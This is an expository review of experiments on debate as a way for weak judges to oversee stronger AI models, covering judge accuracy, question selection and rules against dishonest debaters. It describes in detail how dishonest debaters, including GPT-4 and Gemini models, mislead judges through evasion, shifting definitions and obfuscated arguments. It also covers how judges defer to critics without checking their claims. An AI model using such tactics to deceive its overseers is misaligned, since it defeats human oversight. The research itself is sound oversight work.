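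The tasks fell into three groups. In three reading tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The last group used college-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the standard debate, each side had three turns of up to 150 words.

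Debate beat consultancy in all three groups. On the reading tasks it also beat letting the judge answer without the article, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. Every judge did better still when it simply read the article. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison between debate and the judge answering alone depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037, the probability of a difference at least this large if the protocols were equally good).
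- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. The evidence that debate helps on these tasks is therefore one result at p = 0.037 among many comparisons, and about one comparison in twenty would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if debate had no effect.

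The study's scale was most valuable for showing that an earlier result did not generalise well. Khan and colleagues had found large gains on one of the reading tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that the gains carried over to other reading tasks but were small or absent where nothing was hidden from the judge. They also found that three rounds of debate were no better than one, even though the method relies on rebuttal. Showing the judge worked examples did not help significantly, and asking it to reason step by step first either had no significant effect or made its verdicts worse.

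Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen itself and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, an adviser argues for its own choice unopposed. On tasks with no hidden information, the debating model chose correctly 84% of the time, and the strongest judge had about the same average accuracy under both protocols. But when the model had chosen wrongly, judges caught the error much more often in open debate, and when it had chosen correctly, they were somewhat less likely to agree. Catching wrong answers matters more for training, because otherwise the model is rewarded for its mistakes.

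All of these tests used models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. For debate used in training, the appendix to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes full debates as case studies.

### Changing the strength of debaters and judge

More debates can also show how the results change as the players get stronger. Engels and colleagues treated debate as a game between a judge and a debating model that supplied both sides. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. A judge with rating J beats a debating model with rating D with probability

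1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)),

so equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and a judge 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time. They then compared both ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots.

On questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a capable judge may hold up against very persuasive debaters. Flat ratings for debaters make sense if a stronger model improves the honest and dishonest sides equally. Kenton and colleagues, who had also used Elo ratings, found that the right answer was usually easier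 to argue for, but they saw no clear trend of that advantage growing with the debaters' skill.

The ratings use only 20 questions from each dataset. Thirteen models in each role make 169 pairings, so even one debate per question and pairing gives 3,380 debates per dataset. That is enough to compare models on those 20 questions, but it does not make the questions more representative.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the judge in general ability. They estimated 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games they studied. A random player almost never wins the other games, but a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight at all. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

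### Reading the debates the judge got wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 complete debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. Half came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and half from TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made an error in logic | 11 | 1 |
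| The question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient reading | 0 | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater drew it to part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody could settle the question without outside facts | 0 | 1 |

These errors all lower an accuracy score equally, but they need different fixes. In the logic puzzles, the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw and the judge had failed to use it, so a better debater would probably not have helped. The ambiguous questions needed clearer wording, or rules that make a debater commit to one reading. Only the two cases of an inattentive judge, and perhaps the six ambiguous questions, seem to involve tricks that a model could learn to repeat in training.

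Twenty-four transcripts are too few to measure how common each cause is, but any frequent cause will probably appear among them. A cause behind one error in eight has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 24 randomly chosen errors. But these 24 came from two of the nine tasks, and the strongest judge may err for different reasons on hard science questions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is a larger and more systematic study. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with a proposer arguing alone, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

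The researchers then scored transcripts on whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. For the programming problems, they sampled about 20 transcripts for each type of right and wrong verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had usually checked the answer, with or without a critic. In one of the other two, the judge gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts when the proposer argued alone, but in only 31% when there was a full debate. It had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Its score rose by only 1.4 points (p = 0.23), so a much larger experiment that recorded only the score could have missed the change. A judge that relies on the critic's opinion can be misled if the critic learns to deceive it.

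Large trials are good at finding frequent lapses, judges that are too weak, and rule changes that make no difference, but they give little protection against an argument that none of the debaters has thought of. When a trial produces dishonest wins, someone has to read the debates to find the cause, which is sometimes an error in the answer key. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* ran its protocols on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and compiled a corrected version after the debates exposed tests that did not match the written specifications.

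## Choosing harder questions

After running more debates, the next step on the 2019 list was to choose harder questions. A question is hard only relative to the people or models involved. Debate adds nothing when the judge can answer alone, and when the debaters don't know the answer either, a wrong verdict may have nothing to do with the rules. A useful test question is therefore one that the debaters can answer but the judge can't answer alone.

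How well a set of questions tests debate depends on which models are the debaters and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Working alone, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them and its judge, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge, the older Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%, a gap of 32 points. The puzzles would make a poor test if Gemini 3 Flash were used for the debaters as well, because seven-eighths of them would be too hard for every model in the debate. Experimenters can widen the gap with harder questions or a weaker judge.

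### What OpenAI's team wanted in a question

Barnes and colleagues listed six properties of an ideal debate question:

1. Smart, attentive judges often choose the wrong answer, while debaters reliably choose the right one.
2. The experimenters understand the problem fairly well.
3. No simple argument settles it at once.
4. It needs little formal mathematics.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because they have seen what happens.
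6. Anyone who understands the problem can see that one answer is clearly right.

The first two properties conflict somewhat, since a question that confuses clever judges may also confuse the experimenters. The team accepted this, and read about and discussed each problem until they understood it better than the judges. The third property excluded puzzles that need only one insight, because the team wanted to see debaters combine several lines of reasoning. The team avoided formal mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there.

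The slinky puzzle lacked the fifth property. The underspecified puzzles lacked the sixth, though the team hoped that changing the set-up would often fix this. Within these limits, the team looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple problem.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that range from mechanics to relativity and need careful thought but little calculation. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge saw only in quotations. It preferred physics partly because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, which debate will eventually have to handle.

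### The ice cube with an air bubble

In one of the team's examples, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

Suppose the ice weighs 920 grams. The solid ice takes up about 1,000 cubic centimetres, and a bubble of 200 brings the whole cube to 1,200. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, here 920 cubic centimetres, so 280 cubic centimetres of the cube stick out above the surface, compared with 80 without the bubble. When the ice melts, it becomes 920 cubic centimetres of water, which exactly fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface. The air escapes and weighs almost nothing, so the water level stays the same. The bubble affects only how high the cube floats.

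A dishonest debater can argue for either wrong answer from something true. The cube shrinks when the air leaves, which suggests that the water level falls, but it also floats lower, which suggests that the level rises. A judge may remember that melting ice doesn't change the level of a drink, but that rule can fail in similar puzzles. If the ice held an iron bolt of 10 cubic centimetres, weighing about 79 grams, the floating cube would push aside about 79 cubic centimetres of water to support the bolt. After the ice melted, the bolt would lie on the bottom and push aside only 10, so the level would fall.

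The puzzle fits the team's list well. An experimenter can check the answer with a few lines of arithmetic, while a layperson has to follow several steps about weight and volume, and the dishonest debater may muddle any of them. But its wording still allows the shifts of meaning that caused trouble in the iceberg debate. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. If 150 cubic centimetres of the bubble lie below the waterline, the volume of ice there is 770 cubic centimetres and the volume of water pushed aside is 920.

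### Hidden stories, expert science and checkable answers

Later researchers mostly used ready-made test sets, which differ in what the judge lacks. For reading comprehension, the usual choice is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had annotators answer each question with no time limit and dropped any that most of them called ambiguous or unanswerable. The hard subset contains the questions that every untimed annotator got right but most of five other annotators got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text.

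A "hard" question is one whose answer is hard to find quickly. Annotators judged that hard questions needed at least a third of the story 26.1% of the time, compared with 21.7% for easy ones. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues therefore removed questions that one or two sentences could settle, since a debater would only have had to quote them.

A judge could close this gap by reading the story for half an hour, but the gap expected with stronger AI is in ability. Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University (NYU) ran many of these experiments, wanted a test in which careful judges with plenty of time still have to rely on the debaters. His *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes GPQA, a set of questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. Other specialists in the writer's subfield confirm that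 they can answer each question, and people from a different scientific field confirm that it is difficult even with Google and tens of minutes. Many answers depend on know-how that nobody has written down.

The gap in expertise between debater and judge on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is closer to the one expected with stronger AI. A chemist cannot close it by quoting a page to a physicist, who may not be able to tell a sound rule of thumb from an invented one. But for each question, some human expert still knows the answer. GPQA was at first too hard for the debaters as well. GPT-4 with a search engine got 39% right, and Bowman expected full trials with AI debaters to wait for better models. By 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* listed graduate-level science among the strengths of leading models. Such models can now serve as the expert debaters, but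 weaker models are also improving, so a set that was too hard for debaters in 2023 may soon be too easy for AI judges.

In mathematics, logic and programming, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and a computer can check the result. Any gap between the judge and the debaters is one of ability, as it will be with stronger AI. But in these fields, checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem. In the pairings Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested, the debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. A judge of a research plan or a forecast may not get this advantage. OpenAI's team avoided formal problems because it wanted to study fuzzier reasoning, while Elasky and his colleagues chose them because they could compare every verdict with a reliable answer.

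### Why debate did not help in 2022

Two early trials with QuALITY stories gave negative results. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments as well.

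Only the quotations helped the judges. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. They were also more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument or more quotations. Each extra quotation raised an answer's share by 4.2 points, whether it was right or wrong.

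A single pair of arguments leaves out the rebuttal that debate relies on. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument to each side, replaced the online workers with the best 16 of 32 recruited freelancers and allowed five minutes per judgment. In an update to *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman called this follow-up a quick way to find out whether longer debates on the task were worth trying.

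After reading the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the quotations. The two groups were wrong 20.7% and 17.5% of the time, respectively, and abstained on the rest. When the researchers changed the pay so that answering was worthwhile only with at least 75% certainty, the two groups were wrong almost equally often. None of the effects of the arguments was statistically significant. Raters scored the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

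A year later, judges in the NYU study of human debates were right 84% of the time. Easier questions don't explain the difference, because Michael and colleagues also drew theirs from QuALITY and filtered them to be harder. The time limits probably explain little, because Parrish and colleagues had tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot and found virtually no difference, and most judges answered before their time was up. But even five minutes is too short to read 5,000 words, so these trials did not test judges who work patiently through a long exchange.

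Judges' access to the text is the most likely explanation for the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, judges could look at the story, and the most accurate of the groups that read no arguments also saw the quotations that writers on both sides had picked, so this baseline already contained much of what a debate provides. In 2023, judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted, and the researchers compared debate with an adviser who picked quotations for one side only. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better. The 2023 debates were also longer, and many of the debaters came from a competitive student team. No experiment made these changes one at a time, so how much each contributed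 is unknown.

Comparing debate with consultancy, where a lone AI adviser argues to the judge, can also make a positive result look larger. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers became more persuasive. Julian Michael pointed out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. If half the advisers are wrong, a judge who agrees 90% of the time regardless of the argument will be right only half the time. Michael's group then trained a better calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

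Some questions about the stories had one plainly false answer, and the writer who defended it was at a strong disadvantage. On others, such as questions about a story's mood, the two sides were about equally convincing, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that both answers could be correct, with one merely better. Those questions lack the sixth property on OpenAI's list. A reader may also be right about a mood without being able to name the sentences that created it, so the honest debater has little to quote.

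### When a weak judge gains from debate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran the fullest test of how the gap between debater and judge affects debate. In their setup, a proposer debates a critic, and neither has to lie. After the critic's opening, both give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the proposer's answer is right. They compared debate with open consultancy and with a judge that sees only the answer.

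*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 preprint, covers programming contest problems and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In June the team added three sets of competition math problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?* The figures are macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
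| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

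Elasky and his colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. Debate was clearly better than showing the judge only the answer in just four. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 6 points because consultancy had made the judge worse, and it did no better than the answer alone. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, lost 5 points on mathematics when it read a debate.

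The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge did not predict which judges would gain from debate. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the problems and its judge solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points, and debate helped a great deal. With Qwen3.5-35B as critic and Qwen3-4B as judge, the scores were 65.2% and 52.0%, a gap of 13.2 points, and debate had no effect. For debate to help, the critic had to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could after reading the answer alone, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In both failures on code, the critic's advantage at telling right from wrong was close to zero. The two unsuccessful judges also mostly stopped checking claims once a critic spoke. Because the preprint covers only five pairings, the researchers call this a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law.

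Debate's gain over consultancy also depended on the judge. It fell from 14 points to 3.3 when Qwen3.5-122B replaced a smaller judge and read the same debates on the same 976 programming problems. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801 from the answer alone, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge, but with debate the two scored almost the same, 0.837 and 0.833. The original prompt urged the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own counterexample, and the smaller judge often got the arithmetic wrong and rejected correct answers. This made the questions look harder than they were. With a simpler prompt, debate's gain for that judge fell from 14 points to 7.3.

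Judges who saw only the critic's opening did as well as those who read the full debate, including rebuttals, and their verdicts agreed in 94% to 99% of cases in the preprint's three successful pairings. If the critic's first message is enough to decide the answer, these questions may be hard for the judge but not hard enough to need a debate.

The same approach may stop working on harder questions. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and his colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's opinion without scrutiny, in which case debate would stop helping once questions were too hard for the critic.

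A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who gives balanced verdicts, and that the lone adviser in consultancy pushes the judge towards agreement. Elasky's team calculated that random verdicts with the same share of approvals would differ by about 1 point between debate and consultancy on code, far less than the 14 they had measured. Debate's advantage in plain accuracy was smaller, though. For the larger Qwen models, it was 7.6 points on code and 2.5 on mathematics.

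### Questions picked because judges fail them

Experimenters who want hard questions usually give judges a large set and keep the questions the judges get wrong, but this also keeps the faulty questions. Suppose 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys and a careful judge picks the truly correct answer 90% of the time. The judge then appears to fail 9.5% of the whole set through real mistakes and another 4.5% because the key is wrong. Nearly a third of the questions that look hard are therefore mislabelled, compared with 5% of the whole set. QuALITY's untimed check is meant to prevent this, but a milder form of the problem remains. Annotators called hard questions ambiguous or unanswerable 7.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for easy questions.

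Faulty questions can distort the results of a debate experiment, as happened with BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark that Elasky's team corrected. In an early experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges who read debates on it endorsed 90% of the programs marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks. For the corrected version, language models reviewed all 1,140 tasks and on the first pass found at least one flaw in 646 (57%), most often an instruction with two reasonable readings. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates including both endpoints. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test required nine, so it marked both debaters' answers wrong even though they had produced ten and the judge had agreed.

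Such errors hurt debate more than other methods, because a critic can gain by truthfully pointing out the broken test. The automated review could be wrong, though it independently found nine of ten faults that users had publicly reported.

A judge may also get a question wrong by chance, even if the question is no harder than the others. A judge who has a 60% chance of being right on every question will get about 40% of them wrong. If the experimenters keep only those questions and test the same judge again, the judge will get about 60% right with no help, and the improvement might be wrongly credited to a protocol tested on them. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring the judge's unaided accuracy again after the selection, preferably with new judges. Accuracy can also depend on how the wrong answer is chosen. In the first 2022 study, judges with only the story scored 70.2% when the wrong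 option was one that had fooled hurried readers, and 62.5% when it was the one careful readers had found most tempting. Parrish and colleagues had expected the opposite and had no compelling explanation.

Many candidate question sets are too easy to be useful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal abandoned several logic and programming benchmarks because their models already got nearly every correctly labelled question right, and others because the labels were too poor.

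A known final answer doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. In pilot debates on competition mathematics, a proposer reached the correct number through an unjustified step, and the critic accepted the step. This counts as a success for the judge, although nobody in the debate had checked the argument. In another debate, the proposer gave the wrong answer, 300, to a problem about sharing sweets, and the critic approved it as verified.

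The need for known answers also limits how hard a question can be. A hard question stays in QuALITY only if every unhurried reader answers it correctly, and GPQA requires a second specialist to confirm the answer. Supervisors of stronger AI will face questions whose answers no specialist can confirm. OpenAI's fifth property also keeps test sets from including truths that people have observed but cannot explain, like the behaviour of the slinky.

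## Who argues the wrong side

A hard question tests a protocol only if somebody argues well for the wrong answer. Experimenters have given that job to the people who designed the protocol, outside volunteers and competitive student debaters. The choice affects how strongly an honest win supports the protocol, because the dishonest debater may have lost by misunderstanding the rules, running out of ideas or not trying very hard.

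### The designers as liars

In 2019, members of OpenAI's team and a few contractors played both sides of the debates. They knew the rules well enough to see quickly what a dishonest debater could get away with. The first tactic they found was evasion, as in the exchange about ice of uneven density.

A more attentive judge would not have solved this. As Barnes explained to Filan, someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to follow up. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the team's recursive rules rely on them to pick the disputed point.

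The rules of late 2019 also had both sides build their own cases at the same time, to stop dishonest debaters from controlling the framing. But if every claim in the dishonest case is true and only the overall impression is false, an honest debater who has to pick one claim to dispute has no false claim to pick. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question and spend the next round explaining why the true claims mislead.

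The researchers also stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked which of two answers was better. A dishonest debater can exploit claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king. The change let a debater with only partial knowledge beat an overconfident opponent by giving a hedged answer.

### Recursion step by step

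The rules that Barnes and colleagues favoured at the end of 2019 work like this:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write two to four supporting claims at the same time. Each side has 250 characters for its position and its support together.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again with 250 characters in all.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
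4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, which follows the same steps.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who is right in the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

The team told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful and helpful. A judge who believes this can accept whatever both sides agree on, and can decide the debate on clear evidence of a lie instead of weighing two long arguments.

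The team illustrated the rules with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, the debater says that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), so the next round covers only the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater now has to defend the count of five, and claims that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". The judge could check that claim in a few seconds if it were clear whether "between" includes 5.

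The 2019 rules did not specify who should choose the objection in the fourth step. A judge could only guess, for the same reason that the listener cannot choose between the two physicists. In the 2020 version, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

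Suppose that a debater gains 1 point for a win and loses 0.05 points for each choice. An honest debater who steers six rounds towards a real mistake loses 0.3 points and earns them back by winning. A dishonest debater who also steers six rounds doesn't earn the points back, because the honest argument contains no mistake to find. The deduction was also meant to prevent stalling. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because nobody can use a method whose debates always end in a draw.

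### Cross-examination and the displaced water

Recursion made ambiguity worse because, once a round covers a single claim, the judge sees little of the surrounding argument and a debater can give a word whatever meaning suits that round. In the primes example, if "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, only 7 qualifies and the claim of two primes is false. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice, once in each half. The honest debater has to attack the claim in the first case and the addition in the second, and may not know which case applies until it is too late.

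Barnes first considered making debaters write down, at the start, every claim they might need later. She dropped this idea because no one can foresee every question a hostile opponent will ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who was not one of the project's main researchers but had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the opponent's question to a version of the debater that has no information about what happened later in the debate.

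The resulting rule lets a debater question the copy about an earlier statement, with the question and answer limited to 200 characters each. The debater can ask roughly ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. In the primes example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the claim that there are two primes and wins.

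The iceberg debate is harder because the judge is unsure about the physics as well as the words. The dishonest debater says that the iceberg sinks and displaces more water once its air escapes, so the water spills over. In the ice cube from the previous section, 770 cubic centimetres of ice and 150 of air are below the waterline at first, 920 in all. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, 920 cubic centimetres of ice are below the waterline. That is 150 more of ice than before, but the total is the same, so nothing spills.

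Before deciding what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or the ice and the air.

- If the copy says the ice alone, the displacement does increase, from 770 to 920. The honest debater concedes that and attacks the next step, since water spills over only if the total increases.
- If the copy says the ice and the air, the total stays at 920. The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more, because part of what the phrase refers to has escaped instead of sinking.
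- If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question. If that fails too, the judge gets to read the refusal.

Inconsistent answers do not help the dishonest debater much. If each copy picked one of the two meanings at random, ten copies would all agree only about 0.2% of the time, so the honest debater would almost certainly have a contradiction to quote.

The theoretical argument for cross-examination applies the same idea to a long computation. Suppose the dishonest debater gives a false final result and describes the state of the computer at the start, middle and end. If the descriptions were complete, the honest debater could dispute whichever half contained the error, then half of that half, and so on. About 20 rounds would narrow a dispute over a million steps to a single step. But when the state is too large for the judge to read, the description of the middle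 is vague, so the dishonest debater can have one state in mind when defending the first half and another when defending the second.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate about a single detail of any state. Each answer commits the opponent to one version of the computation, so the honest debater can keep searching for the bad step. Barnes and colleagues concluded that this extends debate, in theory, from problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE) to problems whose solutions it can check in exponentially many steps (NEXP). The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The discovery of obfuscated arguments, whose error neither debater can locate, later showed how much the result depends on that assumption.

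The rule also depends on the two debaters being copies of one model, because the honest debater has to know how the opponent's copies will answer in order to choose the right point to attack. The team compared the resulting training incentive to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Both members of a pair must make the same move or they lose, but the other pair knows any habit that helps them coordinate. The team suspected that this game has no stable solution, so training might never settle.

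Besides replaying human debates from an earlier round, the team sketched a version in which debaters work in pairs and one member of each pair leaves the room. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing a definition, the opponent's partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. The accuser's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess wins the debate. The team had not tried this, and a reader soon spotted a loophole. A blind guess is right half the time, so any pair with less than an even chance of winning should make the accusation, even without any suspicion. By the end of 2020 the team was describing a simpler version, in which the absent partner just answers the question. This gives debaters a reason to leave their partners clear notes on what they mean.

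### The call of August 2020

By August 2020 OpenAI's team was ready to let other people attack the rules. Barnes asked for opponents who were good at deception and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. Barnes also wanted them to be able to follow the harder physics puzzles and a few paradoxes in probability and statistics, and to be free during the day on the American west coast. Judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes for the final round of each debate.

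The announcement offered training and pay to the honest debaters but nothing to the dishonest ones, though people could say whether they would take part only if they were paid or could win prizes. The outsiders also had to learn rules that Barnes called "somewhat complicated".

When Barnes and Christiano reported on the work that December, they did not mention the call or count the dishonest wins. They thanked four people who had taken part in many debates and helped think through problems, along with several paid contractors. One of the four, Chris Painter, had already worked on the 2019 debates as a contractor, so not all four were newcomers.

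The report doesn't show whether fresh opponents found anything the designers would have missed. Barnes had planned to follow the pilot with more opponents or prizes if the rules survived it. By December the team no longer had a protocol it trusted, because obfuscated arguments seemed to work on every physics question it was studying. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that she had stopped working on debate. She thought rule changes had fixed problems such as evasion and ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments needed a completely different approach.

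She also doubted how much people's failure to break a protocol could prove. She hoped to do better than "humans tried to break it and they couldn't so it seems fine" by finding principled reasons why certain rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies. There is such a reason for cross-examination, though it assumes that the liar eventually says something specific.

### Competitive debaters at New York University

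Competitive debaters bring tactics that protocol designers may not think of. Barnes told Filan that teams in American policy debate may ignore the merits of the question and argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them. One team said that its answer would make debating look more fun and that students would benefit. If a judge can be talked out of following the instructions, the other rules do not help, and OpenAI's experiments had assumed that judges would follow their instructions.

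*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used this kind of skill on a larger scale in 2023. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of the NYU debate team. The 19 people who served as debaters and judges were 12 undergraduates from the team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

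The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge could comment and ask questions, and the debaters then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations from the story. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready. The consultant, who argued alone, had twice as much space per turn.

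The scoring gave dishonest debaters a reason to keep trying even when they were losing. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave that debater's answer. A dishonest debater who raised that probability from 10% to 40% still lost, but the score rose from −3.3 to −1.3. The researchers kept separate rankings for honest debaters, dishonest debaters and judges, and asked people to aim for the best average in each. They paid people by the hour, regardless of results.

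| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent although many shared a story and some shared a question. The researchers began the human debates in February 2023 but added the consultancies in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July, so the mix of participants differed between settings.

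The consultancies are the best measure of how well these people could lie. Judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant defended it, but only 16% of the time in debates, where an opponent argued for the right answer. GPT-4 was much less convincing when it lied. Judges were right in 87% of its sessions when it defended a wrong answer and in only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because they knew its answer was wrong once they caught it in a clumsy lie. GPT-4 also repeated itself more than people did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had already appeared, compared with 3% in debates between people.

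GPT-4's results are therefore weak evidence on whether debate can withstand a skilled liar, since a model that lies badly makes consultancy look safe. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 lied badly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, and that they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions.

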